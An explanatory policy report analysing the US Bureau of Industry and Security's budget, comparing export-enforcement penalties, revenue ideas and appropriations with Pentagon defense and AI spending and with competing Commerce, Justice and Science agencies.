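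A proper plan would also have to specify how much to spend on things other than agents. Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) quotes a former senior BIS agent, Dunlap, who wanted more agents but also more analysts, more administrative staff in Washington, better computer systems and better data analysis. He said agents can feel less well equipped than some lawmakers may imagine.

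### Do agents earn back their cost?

Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to Mondaq. If the new agents did the same, the fines would cover the cost of the increase.

The best official evidence is from FY2025. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the head of Export Enforcement, reports that his unit received $87 million that year and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties. The unit also generated more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures (assets that courts take from offenders) and $5 million in restitution. The total, about $278 million, is 3.2 times the unit's budget.

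That just reaches the bottom of Lutnick's range, but only if forfeitures and restitution count as fines. Penalties alone were 2.2 times the budget, even though FY2025 was a good year.

| Period | What the total includes | Amount | Enforcement's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Civil penalties and criminal fines | about $11.5M | $86M | 0.1 |
| FY2024 | The same, plus forfeitures and restitution | about $29.5M | $86M | 0.3 |
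| FY2025 | Criminal and administrative penalties | $192M | $87M | 2.2 |
| FY2025 | The same, plus forfeitures and restitution | about $278M | $87M | 3.2 |
| First six and a half months of FY2026 | Civil penalties only | $258M | $122M for the full year | 2.1 |

In FY2024, Enforcement brought in about a third of what it cost, even on the broadest count. Over FY2024 and FY2025 together, it covered its costs, bringing in about 1.8 times what it cost, or 1.2 times if only penalties are counted.

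#### Where the higher estimates come from

The FY2026 budget request claims that each special agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. That is about nine and a half times the average cost of an enforcement position in FY2024, so it may be the source of Lutnick's "10 times".

The average is hard to reconcile with the other figures. With 150 agents, it would mean about $500 million a year, far more than in FY2024 or FY2025. Even if BIS had averaged only 100 agents, the total since 2012 would be around $4 billion. The two very large penalties named in the request, $1.19 billion against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE and $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, total only about $1.5 billion. BIS may be counting penalties from cases it worked on with other agencies, in which case its agents did not bring in the money alone.

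#### A few large settlements

Most of the penalty money in recent years has come from very few cases. Applied Materials' civil penalty, which Mondaq's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* puts at about $252.5 million, made up 98 percent of the civil penalties that BIS imposed in the first six and a half months of FY2026. The rest totaled about $6 million.

The big case in FY2025 was against Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$140 Million Penalty for Illegal Exports* explains that Cadence agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties and more than $95 million in civil ones. The Justice Department and BIS each credited part of what Cadence paid to the other, so the company owed a little over $140 million in total. Adding the two announced penalties gives $213 million, which counts about $70 million twice.

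Without Cadence, Enforcement's return for FY2025 falls from 3.2 times its budget to about 1.6 times if Peters counted the net amount, or about 0.7 times if he counted both Cadence penalties in full. In the second case, the rest of the unit's work that year would have brought in less than it cost.

The number of cases shows a different pattern from the dollar totals. The Volkov Law Group's *Episode 389 — Review of 2025 Trade Enforcement* reports that criminal trade enforcement was slower in 2025 than in 2024, while BIS's administrative enforcement increased. The firm considers the criminal slowdown normal when a new administration takes over.

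#### Why the official totals differ

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, while Peters put the total at $192 million. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* partly explains the difference, stating that the $324 million covers the calendar year and includes both civil and criminal penalties. Peters used the fiscal year, October 2024 through September 2025.

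The different dates could account for the whole $132 million gap if BIS penalties were unusually high in the last quarter of 2025. Different counting could also explain some of it, since including both Cadence penalties in full would add about $70 million and including forfeitures would add more.

It is also unclear how much of the money has arrived. The annual report describes the $324 million as penalties BIS "imposed", but compares it with penalties "collected" earlier. Collection can come years after a penalty is imposed. Seagate, for instance, agreed to pay its $300 million in installments over five years.

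Kessler said penalties rose "more than 18-fold", from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, though his own numbers give about 20-fold. He presented this as proof that penalties were "anemic" before the Trump administration. But 2024 was an unusually low year. Export Compliance Daily's *Expect Dramatic Increase in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025) notes that BIS imposed the record penalty, on Seagate, in 2023, under Biden. The 2025 total is 8 percent higher than that one penalty.

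#### Would the new agents earn as much?

If Congress gave Enforcement the full $301 million, the unit would need to collect about $900 million a year to bring in three times its budget. That equals between three and four settlements the size of Applied Materials' each year. Bringing in ten times its budget would take about twelve.

I see no good reason to expect additional enforcement to pay for itself through penalties. Big penalties require a big company that did a lot of business in violation of the rules and has money the US government can reach. BIS presumably pursues the most promising of these cases already. Many of the additional cases would involve small smugglers and front companies, which can seriously damage national security but have almost nothing to pay with.

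However, overworked agents may be leaving some large cases untouched. BIS argues that high caseloads reduce the penalties it imposes, and that more agents would lead to large penalties more often. This is plausible, and one more case like Cadence every year would cover most of the cost of the added staff. But nobody has shown that the number of agents limits the number of such cases.

The ratios also leave out some costs. Enforcement's $87 million doesn't cover the Justice Department prosecutors who bring the criminal cases, the BIS lawyers who handle the civil ones, or the Export Administration engineers who provide technical evidence.

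Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum penalties. He contrasted the dual-use limit with the arms-export limit, which is about $1.2 million per violation. But the dual-use limit can rise to twice the value of the transaction, so it is already higher than the arms-export limit for any transaction worth more than about $600,000. Copying the arms-export figure would mainly affect small deals and would add little revenue from penalties on large shipments of AI servers.

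Fines are a poor measure of enforcement because stopping a shipment before it leaves the country may bring in no fine, yet it is better for national security than punishing the exporter five years later. In FY2024, when penalties were only about $11.5 million, Enforcement detained more than 700 shipments worth over $313 million and completed more than 2,600 seizures.

### Who keeps the money?

BIS can't spend the fines. Its civil penalties go to the Treasury, because federal law generally requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it there unless Congress has allowed their agency to keep it. Most federal criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, which supports victims' services, and restitution goes to the victims themselves. Forfeited assets usually go to funds that help pay for law enforcement at the Justice or Treasury departments.

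BIS's appropriation does let it keep certain payments for materials and services it provides, but this does not extend to penalties.

So enforcement can "pay for itself" only in the sense that the government as a whole takes in more from it than it spends on it. That doesn't help appropriators much, because a $252 million settlement doesn't raise the ceiling on the CJS bill, and the $152 million for new agents still has to fit under that ceiling.

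#### License fees

BIS cannot charge exporters for licenses either. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee for submitting or processing an application, so Congress would have to change the law first. The State Department does charge arms manufacturers and exporters a registration fee.

A fee of about $2,400 per application would cover Export Administration's entire FY2024 budget, based on the 30,500 applications in 2025. That amount is trivial for a company selling $100 million worth of servers but could matter to a small exporter. Funding all of BIS at the level of the FY2027 request would take a fee of nearly $15,000. Paying a fee would also give exporters a stronger claim to timely decisions.

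#### The proposed whistleblower fund

BIS can already pay informers, but it has to do so from its appropriation, leaving less for salaries. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create a separate fund financed by export-control fines. People whose information led to a successful case could receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected.

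On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the award would be between $25 million and $76 million, which the government would pay only after collecting the fine. Employees and business partners can see things that an agent cannot, such as a customer's real identity or an instruction to change the paperwork. The bill would let some of the fines pay for enforcement without giving BIS an open-ended reason to maximize them.

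However, the fund would increase BIS's need for agents and analysts, who would have to read the additional tips, discard the bad ones and investigate the rest.

#### The government's share of chip sales

The Trump administration has also tried to make money from legal chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent.

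Taking a share of sales in return for a license raises two legal problems. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits license fees, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232. Nvidia's chips are largely made in Taiwan, so the government can charge the tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, which legally makes it a tax on imports.

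A 25 percent share of $1 billion in sales would yield $250 million, more than the BIS budget for FY2026. But Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee on April 22, 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, so the 25 percent share of those sales had raised no money by then.

Any tariff revenue would go to the Treasury, and BIS would receive none of it unless Congress decided otherwise. The bureau would still have to do the extra work the sales create, such as reviewing license applications and checking that the chips stay with approved customers.

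## How does the bureau's budget compare with defense spending?

In FY2026, Congress put about $3,600 into the annual Defense bill for every dollar it gave BIS. The Senate's FY2027 texts, with $1.072 trillion for defense and $414.2 million for BIS, would lower that to about $2,600. Both numbers depend on what counts as defense spending, and mixing fiscal years can produce a figure as high as $6,400 even if the underlying amounts are accurate.

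### What counts as defense spending?

The narrowest usual meaning of "defense spending" is the Defense bill, one of the twelve annual spending bills. For FY2026 it provided $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The House bill for FY2027 would provide $1,072.2 billion, which is $234 billion more, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republicans Unveil $1 Trillion+ Defense Funding Bill, Largest in History* (2026). Akin gives the same total, to the nearest billion, for the Senate draft.

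The Defense Department's own budget is a little larger than the defense appropriations bill because its money for military construction, among other things, comes through a separate bill, as Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026) explains. The department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) puts its regular budget at $857.6 billion for FY2026 and its FY2027 request at $1.1 trillion (Department of War, *Overview*, 2026).

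The national-defense budget function, or "050", is a still wider measure that groups spending by purpose rather than by agency. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) divides it into the Defense Department, atomic energy defense programs and other defense-related activities. For FY2027 the administration requested about $1.1 trillion, $42 billion and $12 billion for these, respectively, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The function may include some of BIS's budget, since the bureau classes part of it as defense-related, but the overlap would be far too small to affect any ratio.

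Each of these totals can also include reconciliation money.

| Meaning of "defense spending" | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense bill | $838.7B enacted | $1,072B in both the House bill and the Senate draft |
| Defense Department, regular budget | $857.6B enacted | $1,100B requested |
| Defense Department, with reconciliation | $1,009.1B enacted | $1,450B requested |
| National-defense function | $890.6B authorized | about $1,150B requested |
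| National-defense function, with reconciliation | about $1,050B | about $1,500B requested |

The $890.6 billion is the amount Congress authorized in its yearly defense policy act, which provides no money and omits some defense-related programs that the armed services committees don't oversee. The $1,050 billion is an estimate. Adding the Pentagon's $151.5 billion of reconciliation money to the authorization gives $1,042 billion, and working back from the Pentagon's claim that its $1.5 trillion request is an increase of about 42 percent gives $1,056 billion.

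Two different FY2026 defense budget figures are called "trillion-dollar" budgets and are easy to confuse. The Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget* lists a request of $1.01 trillion for the whole national-defense function. The "$1 trillion topline" in the department's later budget book covers the department alone. It exceeds the $961.6 billion requested for the department because Congress added more reconciliation money than the administration had asked for.

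The FY2027 totals that include reconciliation are the least reliable in the table, because they assume Congress passes another $350 billion. Defense One (2026) reported in August that several Republican lawmakers saw too little support for a bill that size, and that the party was working on a smaller one with $60 billion for the Pentagon. From January 3, any such bill would also need Democratic votes.

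Senate appropriators have moved $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request into their regular Defense bill, so adding the full request to the Senate's $1.072 trillion would count that amount twice.

### The ratios, like for like

This table shows the dollars of defense spending for each dollar of BIS's budget and of Export Enforcement's. The FY2026 ratios use the amounts Congress provided ($235.0 million for BIS and $122 million for Export Enforcement). The FY2027 ratios use the request ($450 million and $301 million), which the House committee's bill would fund in full. Results are rounded to the nearest hundred.

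| Defense spending | BIS, FY2026 | Enforcement, FY2026 | BIS, FY2027 | Enforcement, FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense bill (House version for FY2027) | 3,600 | 6,900 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Department, regular budget | 3,600 | 7,000 | 2,400 | 3,700 |
| Department, with reconciliation | 4,300 | 8,300 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| National-defense function | 3,800 | 7,300 | 2,600 | 3,800 |
| Function, with reconciliation | 4,500 | 8,600 | 3,300 | 5,000 |

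The Defense bill is probably the best denominator for most purposes. The same two committees write it and the CJS bill each year, so the comparison shows what appropriators chose in a given year. Reconciliation money is harder to compare with a yearly budget. A defense official at the FY2026 briefing described that year's reconciliation money as "ten-year money", whereas BIS spends most of its money on people it must pay again the next year.

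The ratio of $6,400 in defense spending to every $1 for BIS comes from dividing the $1.5 trillion defense request for FY2027 by BIS's FY2026 budget. It compares money the administration has requested for the Pentagon with money BIS already has, and leaves out that the administration also wants to nearly double BIS's budget.

BIS's budget would grow faster than defense spending under any of the FY2027 proposals. The House bills would raise BIS's budget by 91.5 percent and the Defense bill's funding by 28 percent. Defense would still gain far more in dollars, since its $234 billion increase is about a thousand times BIS's FY2026 budget. Until Congress finishes the FY2027 bills, the stopgap keeps the ratio between the two budgets close to its FY2026 level, with the Defense bill providing the equivalent of BIS's annual budget about every two and a half hours.

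### AI and autonomy at the Pentagon

Most defense money goes to things that chip controls can't replace, such as pay, fuel and barracks, so comparing the bureau's budget with military AI spending is more informative. That comparison is harder to make because the Pentagon has only recently begun publishing totals for AI spending.

For FY2026 the Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, the first time the subject had its own section in the department's budget. About $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software and other supporting technology. The official transcript gives $7.34 million for underwater systems, but Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million. The larger figure must be right, since without it the parts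 fall almost $900 million short of the total.

The $13.4 billion is the total for autonomy, not AI. A reporter at the briefing asked for the AI total, and the defense official gave the autonomy figure instead. A Navy official added that AI was spread through many of the service's weapon systems. The autonomy funding is itself spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), so the total depends a good deal on what the Pentagon labels as autonomous.

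The FY2027 request has separate totals for AI and autonomy. The $58.5 billion for AI also covers the military's project to link sensors, commanders and weapons in one network. It includes:

- $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centers, with extra commercial capacity for busy periods
- $6.8 billion to build AI into existing platforms and office systems
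- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, which supports battlefield decisions, and a related network for directing fire
- $2.2 billion for research

Another $54.0 billion would go to autonomous and remotely operated systems. Counter-drone technology, most of which is not included in that figure, brings the drone total to about $75 billion.

| FY2027 Pentagon request | Amount | Per dollar for BIS | Per dollar for Enforcement |
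|---|---|---|---|
| AI and networked command | $58.5B | $130 | $194 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0B | $120 | $179 |
| Both | $112.5B | $250 | $374 |
| Both, without the AI Arsenal and the drone money in the reconciliation request | $27.3B | $61 | $91 |

The last row matters most for now, because about three-quarters of the $112.5 billion depends on the reconciliation bill. Without that bill, the autonomy request is $14.8 billion, only about 10 percent above the FY2026 figure. The Senate's draft Defense bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk, or about $15 for each dollar the Senate proposes for BIS.

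The AI Arsenal is the closest match to BIS's own work. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes it as a replacement for scattered clusters of graphics processors, the type of chip that BIS tries to keep from the Chinese military. The administration wants to spend $46.0 billion on this AI computing for the government, or about $153 for every dollar it spends on Export Enforcement, which also polices many goods besides chips. But that money is meant to last several years. Spread over five, it would be $9.2 billion a year, or about $31 per enforcement dollar.

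One Pentagon office had almost the same budget as BIS in FY2026. The Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones with US commandos, had $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). For FY2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, while BIS's request is 1.9 times its FY2026 budget. The administration thus treated two offices with similar budgets very differently in its requests, but the eventual gap may be far smaller because the Senate draft would give the drone group an additional $3 billion.

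### Smuggled chips and fighter jets

The trade that BIS polices is also large relative to its budget. In its letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation cited Justice Department cases showing that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips into China. Even $2 billion would be more than eight times BIS's FY2026 budget. The illegal sales in the Applied Materials case alone were worth about $126 million (half the penalty in that case), slightly more than Export Enforcement's budget for the year.

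The FY2027 reconciliation request includes 14 F-35A fighters for $1.707 billion, or about $122 million each. One fighter costs as much as Export Enforcement's FY2026 budget, and two cost slightly more than the whole bureau's. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $427 million for three uncrewed surface vessels and the testing of their payloads, slightly more than the Senate draft would provide for BIS.

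The Pentagon proposed canceling the E-7 radar plane in FY2026, partly because its cost had risen from $588 million to $724 million per aircraft. That $136 million increase for a single plane was more than Export Enforcement received that year. House appropriators restored funding for the E-7 in their FY2027 bill.

These comparisons are partly misleading because they set the one-time price of a fighter, which may fly for decades at further cost, against expenses such as agents' salaries that recur every year. Giving up one F-35A would pay for only one year of Export Enforcement.

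People also draw opposite conclusions from such comparisons. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the BIS increase, arguing that each enforcement dollar helps protect the "far larger investments" that companies, researchers and taxpayers are making in advanced technology. Senator Tim Kaine objected to the size of the Pentagon's budget, contrasting its "staggering" growth with cuts to Medicaid and food assistance, according to the Congressional Research Service. Representative Seth Moulton proposed cutting $150 billion from the House defense policy bill, more than 300 times what BIS requested, but the committee rejected his proposal. A ratio of 1 to 2,600 is consistent with BIS being too small, the Pentagon being too big, or both budgets being about right.

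### Is it cheaper to deny chips than to outbuild China?

The letter compares BIS with investment in technology. The same reasoning applies to the military balance, where it has four steps:

1. Advanced chips improve China's armed forces, for example through better drones, intelligence analysis and cyber operations.
2. China can't yet make or buy enough equivalent chips elsewhere.
3. Enforcement reduces the number that reach the Chinese military.
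4. The United States can then keep a given military advantage with less spending of its own.

If all four hold, enforcement doesn't have to achieve much to be worth its cost. The $215 million increase requested for BIS is about 0.5 percent of the cost of the AI Arsenal, so the increase would pay for itself if it let the Pentagon keep the same lead over China with half a percent less computing. The saving needed is only 0.02 percent of the whole Defense bill. Supporters can reasonably say that even a small chance of a large effect justifies the money.

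The budget affects the third step, which also depends on policy. More agents can't keep a chip out of China if the government has licensed its sale there, as it has been willing to do with Nvidia's H200. If China can make good substitutes, the second step fails and even a well-enforced control saves the Pentagon very little.

#### A low bar is not evidence

The break-even calculation could justify almost any small program. The Pentagon has requested $189 million for an Economic Defense Unit to coordinate its loans, investments and other economic tools. That unit would also break even if it made the spending in the Defense bill 0.02 percent more effective, as would an extra $200 million for ship maintenance or language training. The calculation doesn't show which of these should be funded first.

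Appropriators need an estimate of what an additional dollar would achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls give the United States a military benefit worth $10 billion a year. That is a return of more than 40 to 1 on BIS's $235 million budget. But suppose also that $9.5 billion of the benefit exists because large American companies read and obey the rules. Policing then accounts for the other $500 million, or about $4 for each dollar of Export Enforcement's FY2026 budget. That figure is an average, and an additional agent could add more or less per dollar.

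Hiring more agents could bring either diminishing or increasing returns. If agents already take the most important cases, new agents will get weaker leads. But smuggling moves to wherever checks are rare, so a small force may achieve little until it covers enough countries, and then its results may improve quickly. The size of the Pentagon's budget doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

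#### Regulators are cheap

BIS would have a tiny budget next to the Pentagon's even if Congress gave it all the money it could use, because an export rule costs roughly the same to write whether it covers ten companies or ten thousand, and the companies do most of the work of applying it. The military's costs, by contrast, rise with everything it does. For FY2027, the administration requested $205.1 billion for military personnel and $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army, or about $4.3 million each.

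Comparing BIS with agencies that do similar work, as BIS did with its agents' caseloads, would be a better test of whether it is underfunded. These comparisons are also imperfect because cases differ in difficulty, but they at least involve people doing the same job.

The Pentagon's administrative spending is a more useful comparison than its weapons spending because, like the BIS budget, it pays for staff and systems. The department plans to spend $1.7 billion in FY2027 on passing its financial audit, nearly four times the BIS request. The comparison can't show how many agents BIS needs, but it makes it hard to argue that the federal government can't afford another $215 million for the bureau. Appropriators still have to find that money within the CJS ceiling.

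#### Companies pay much of the bill

BIS's budget is also a poor measure of what the controls cost, so the argument that they are cheap holds only for the Treasury. Exporters pay staff to classify goods and check customers, and chipmakers lose sales. If a control prevents $10 billion in sales at a 40 percent profit margin, the company loses $4 billion in profit, almost nine times the BIS request. Some of that money might have gone into research on better chips.

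Chip controls may also have indirect costs for the government. The Pentagon's FY2027 request includes $48.8 billion for critical minerals, partly to counter foreign adversaries' control of those markets. The budget book doesn't attribute any of this spending to chip controls. But if retaliation for the controls accounted for even 1 percent of it, the cost would be $488 million, more than the entire BIS request.

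These costs weaken the case that denying China chips is a bargain compared with building weapons. They are a weaker argument against a bigger enforcement budget, because law-abiding companies stop their Chinese sales when a rule takes effect, no matter how many agents BIS has. Additional agents mostly take business away from people who break the rule. Honest exporters would face some extra checks and paperwork, but they would also lose fewer orders to competitors who cheat.

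## Which agencies compete for AI and chip money, and how is the contest decided?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its money from the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill, so it competes most directly with the other agencies in that bill. They include NASA, the FBI, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, which includes the weather service), the National Science Foundation (NSF, which funds university research) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, which develops measurements and technical standards). If Congress canceled a $122 million fighter jet, BIS would not receive any of the savings, because the jet is funded through a different bill.

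The Pentagon's budget affects BIS indirectly, because a few people in the White House and Congress decide how to divide money between defense and everything else.

### How the ceiling turns agencies into rivals

Suppose a senator wants to raise BIS's funding from the Senate draft's $414.2 million to the $450 million the President requested. If the CJS draft already uses its whole allocation, she has to take the extra $35.8 million from another agency in that bill. That would be about 0.14 percent of NASA's funding or 0.4 percent of NSF's. Cutting a Pentagon program would not make room for the increase, because the Defense bill has its own ceiling. Under the Congressional Budget Act, any senator can object to a bill that exceeds its allocation, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes.

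The full Appropriations Committee can move money from one bill to another by revising the allocations. But all twelve subcommittee chairs want larger allocations, so raising one to fund BIS would invite requests from the other eleven.

BIS has done well under this system, though it started from a very low base. The Congressional Research Service lists BIS's appropriation at $112.5 million for FY2017, and it had grown 109 percent by FY2026. Over the same years, NASA's appropriation grew 24 percent, the FBI's 18 percent and NSF's 17 percent. BIS's share of all CJS money rose from 0.17 percent to 0.28 percent.

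### Who gains and who loses in the House bill

The FY2027 House bill shows the trade-offs most clearly. It would increase BIS's budget by $215 million while cutting the Commerce Department's total budget by $981 million, or 8.8 percent. It would also cut NIST by $547 million and NSF, which is outside Commerce, by $1.75 billion.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The House column shows the bill as the subcommittee took it up on April 29, 2026, and the Senate column shows the November 12 draft, with most of the larger amounts rounded. The International Trade Administration's figures exclude the fees it collects.

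| Agency | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 235 | 450 | 450 | 414 |
| International Trade Administration | 562 | 420 | 420 | 578 |
| NIST | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Census Bureau | 1,490 | 2,012 | 1,490 | 1,945 |
| NOAA | 6,171 | 4,971 | 5,851 | 6,200 |
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,963 | 7,000 | 8,800 |
| FBI | 10,625 | 12,530 | 11,405 | 11,500 |
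| NASA | 24,438 | 18,829 | 24,438 | 24,900 |

Paying for export enforcement doesn't explain most of the cuts to science in the House column, because BIS's increase is too small. The House would add $215 million to BIS's $235 million, which equals about 18 percent of the roughly $1.2 billion in cuts to other Commerce agencies. If the House had given that $215 million to NIST instead, NIST would still have lost $332 million.

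The Justice Department would gain much more, $1.563 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's summary lists increases of $781 million for the FBI and $760 million for the account that pays for holding federal prisoners before trial or sentencing. Each is more than three times the increase for BIS.

Appropriators can give agencies more than the spending ceiling seems to allow by offsetting some of the spending with savings, such as canceling old unspent money or limiting what the Crime Victims Fund pays out in a year. The four parts of the House bill add up to about $81.1 billion, but its official total is $77.3 billion, so offsets presumably cover the other $3.8 billion. The same calculation for FY2026 gives a gap of about $4.6 billion.

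The bill's official total falls by $670 million, but the money for agencies falls by almost $1.5 billion. Smaller offsets account for the difference of roughly $800 million, which is nearly four times the increase for BIS.

The NIST cut is measured against FY2026, when the agency received its highest appropriation in the ten years that the Congressional Research Service lists, including $386 million for construction. The House's $1.3 billion would still be about $143 million more than NIST received in FY2025. A high starting point doesn't explain the NSF cut, because $7 billion would be that agency's lowest appropriation since before FY2017, even without adjusting for inflation.

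The President had asked for much deeper cuts than the House made. His request would have cut NSF's budget by 55 percent, NIST's by 54 percent and NASA's by 23 percent. It would have cut Commerce's by 12.4 percent, but that figure counts $600 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which he proposed moving into the department. Without that transfer, the cut to Commerce's existing agencies would have been nearly 18 percent.

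### A bigger Senate ceiling, but less for BIS

The Senate draft totals $81.06 billion, about $3.7 billion more than the House bill, but it proposed $35.8 million less for BIS. The size of the ceiling therefore does not decide what BIS gets.

About half of the $3.7 billion would go to NSF, which would get $8.8 billion, almost exactly what it has now. The Census Bureau would get $454 million more than in the House bill because it is preparing for the 2030 count, which the Senate Appropriations Committee calls a constitutional obligation. NASA, NOAA and the International Trade Administration would also get more than in the House bill.

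The Senate draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST, less than the House's $1.3 billion, although it otherwise protects science. The rounded Senate figure may leave out some of NIST's construction money.

The two chambers disagree more about promoting exports than about restricting them. The House would cut the International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes American exports, by $142 million, even though its bill also supports the President's order to promote exports of American AI technology. Under the House bill, BIS would have a bigger budget than ITA. BIS's budget is currently the smaller of the two and would remain so under the Senate draft.

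The House and Senate proposals also show that Congress could give BIS a large increase without cutting science funding. The Senate would keep NSF's budget flat and raise BIS's by $179 million.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft makes $94 million of the $414.2 million for BIS, or about 23 percent, available until spent. If the money arrived late in the fiscal year, BIS would not have to rush to spend that part by September 30, as it would with a simple one-year appropriation.

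### How much of BIS's money counts as defense?

The House ceiling has two parts, $7.234 billion for defense and $70.107 billion for everything else. The defense part pays for national-security work at agencies outside the Pentagon, and much of it probably goes to the FBI's counterintelligence work.

BIS classed $239.2 million, or 79 percent, of its $303 million FY2026 request as defense-related. The FY2024 share was about 61 percent, judging from the same exhibit. If the FY2027 share falls in that range, about $277 million to $355 million of the $450 million request counts as defense, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of the defense part of the House ceiling.

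So if appropriators treat the two parts as separate limits, most of BIS's $215 million increase would compete with the FBI and other national-security work, and only about $45 million to $83 million would compete with NSF, NOAA and the rest. These amounts assume that appropriators classify BIS's money as BIS does, and that the defense share of the increase is the same as for the whole budget.

The distinction matters more in years when the law caps defense and non-defense spending separately, as it did in FY2025. It could also matter in FY2027 if the final deal raises defense spending much faster than domestic spending, because BIS could then receive more money than its location in a Commerce bill would suggest.

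None of this gives BIS access to the Pentagon's budget. BIS funding that counts as defense spending still has to fit into the CJS bill.

### Where money could move between the bills

The White House budget office has the first chance to move money across these boundaries. It reviews all the agencies' requests before Congress sees them, so it could cut a Pentagon program and raise BIS's budget by the same amount. For FY2027, the President requested 9 percent less for the CJS agencies as a group but more for BIS. Among Commerce's existing accounts, only the census account had a larger requested increase in dollars.

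The next opportunity comes when congressional leaders and the heads of the appropriations committees negotiate the toplines, the totals for defense and non-defense spending. Steptoe wrote on November 20 that hundreds of billions of dollars separated the two parties' toplines. Moving 0.1 percent of the Senate's Defense total to the CJS bill would provide about $1.07 billion, five times BIS's requested increase.

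Senate appropriators showed that large sums can move when they shifted $69 billion from the reconciliation request to the regular Defense bill. This could affect BIS in either direction:

- If leaders set one overall total first, additional money in the Defense bill leaves less for the other eleven bills.
- If Republicans need Democratic votes for the defense money, Democrats can demand more domestic spending in return, and some of that could raise the CJS ceiling.

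The second outcome has become more likely since the midterms. CBS News reports that Senate Republicans are open to working with Democrats on defense money instead of passing it without them. Democrats would still have to include BIS funding in what they ask for in return.

#### Reconciliation

Congress could fund BIS through reconciliation without using any of the CJS ceiling, but the current $350 billion reconciliation request is for defense. MeriTalk lists $113.1 billion for the defense industrial base, $102.5 billion for new technologies and autonomous systems, $17.1 billion for missile defense and $11.7 billion for space. The $215 million increase for BIS would equal about 0.06 percent of the package.

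The package may never pass. Senator Chris Coons, who is in line to chair the Senate's defense spending panel, says Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Coons*. He expects the final defense total to be much closer to $1 trillion than to $1.5 trillion. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in the yearly bills. That argument applies even more strongly to the salaries of export-control agents.

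#### The stopgap

The White House's list of exceptions for the next stopgap funding bill includes $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile-defense program and more than $21 billion for two submarine programs. According to Rosenberg, the White House also warns that the Army and Navy could owe up to $4.4 billion in cancellation charges if Tomahawk missile production has no funding by June 2027.

That one charge is nearly 19 times BIS's yearly budget. It also gives the Pentagon an advantage in the argument, because a canceled contract has a known price and date. BIS can't say how many chips smugglers will move while it waits six months to hire agents, so it has a harder time justifying an exception, even if the delay does as much harm.

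Other domestic agencies want exceptions. The Transportation Secretary asked for $50.1 billion in emergency money for air traffic control, 213 times BIS's budget, after a technical failure grounded flights across the country. Steptoe found members of both parties skeptical of the request.

Negotiators may not want to add much to a stopgap funding bill. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Quote of the Day* on December 4 that DeLauro had said "no way" to combining the stopgap with the yearly defense policy bill and other priorities, because the extra items could keep it from passing. Senate Democrats were offering to fund some Pentagon needs in exchange for limits on offensive action against Iran. Some Republican senators were reportedly receptive, but it was unclear whether Trump or House Republicans would agree. An increase for BIS would be tiny and probably uncontroversial, but someone would have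 to make it a priority in negotiations about a war.

### The other agencies with a claim

Many other agencies work on AI or chips, but most pay for this work from accounts that also cover other things, so they can't be ranked by AI and chip spending. This table gives the closest useful budget for each. Amounts are for FY2026 unless otherwise noted.

| Agency or program | Source of money | Work on AI or chips | Closest budget figure |
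|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CJS bill | Tests advanced AI models for security risks | Part of NIST's $1,249M research account |
| CHIPS program | 2022 law | Subsidizes US chip factories and research | $50B, provided in 2022 for several years |
| Justice's National Security Division | CJS bill | Helps prosecute export-control cases | $117M |
| Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office | Defense bill | Supports military AI systems | Part of the Pentagon's budget |
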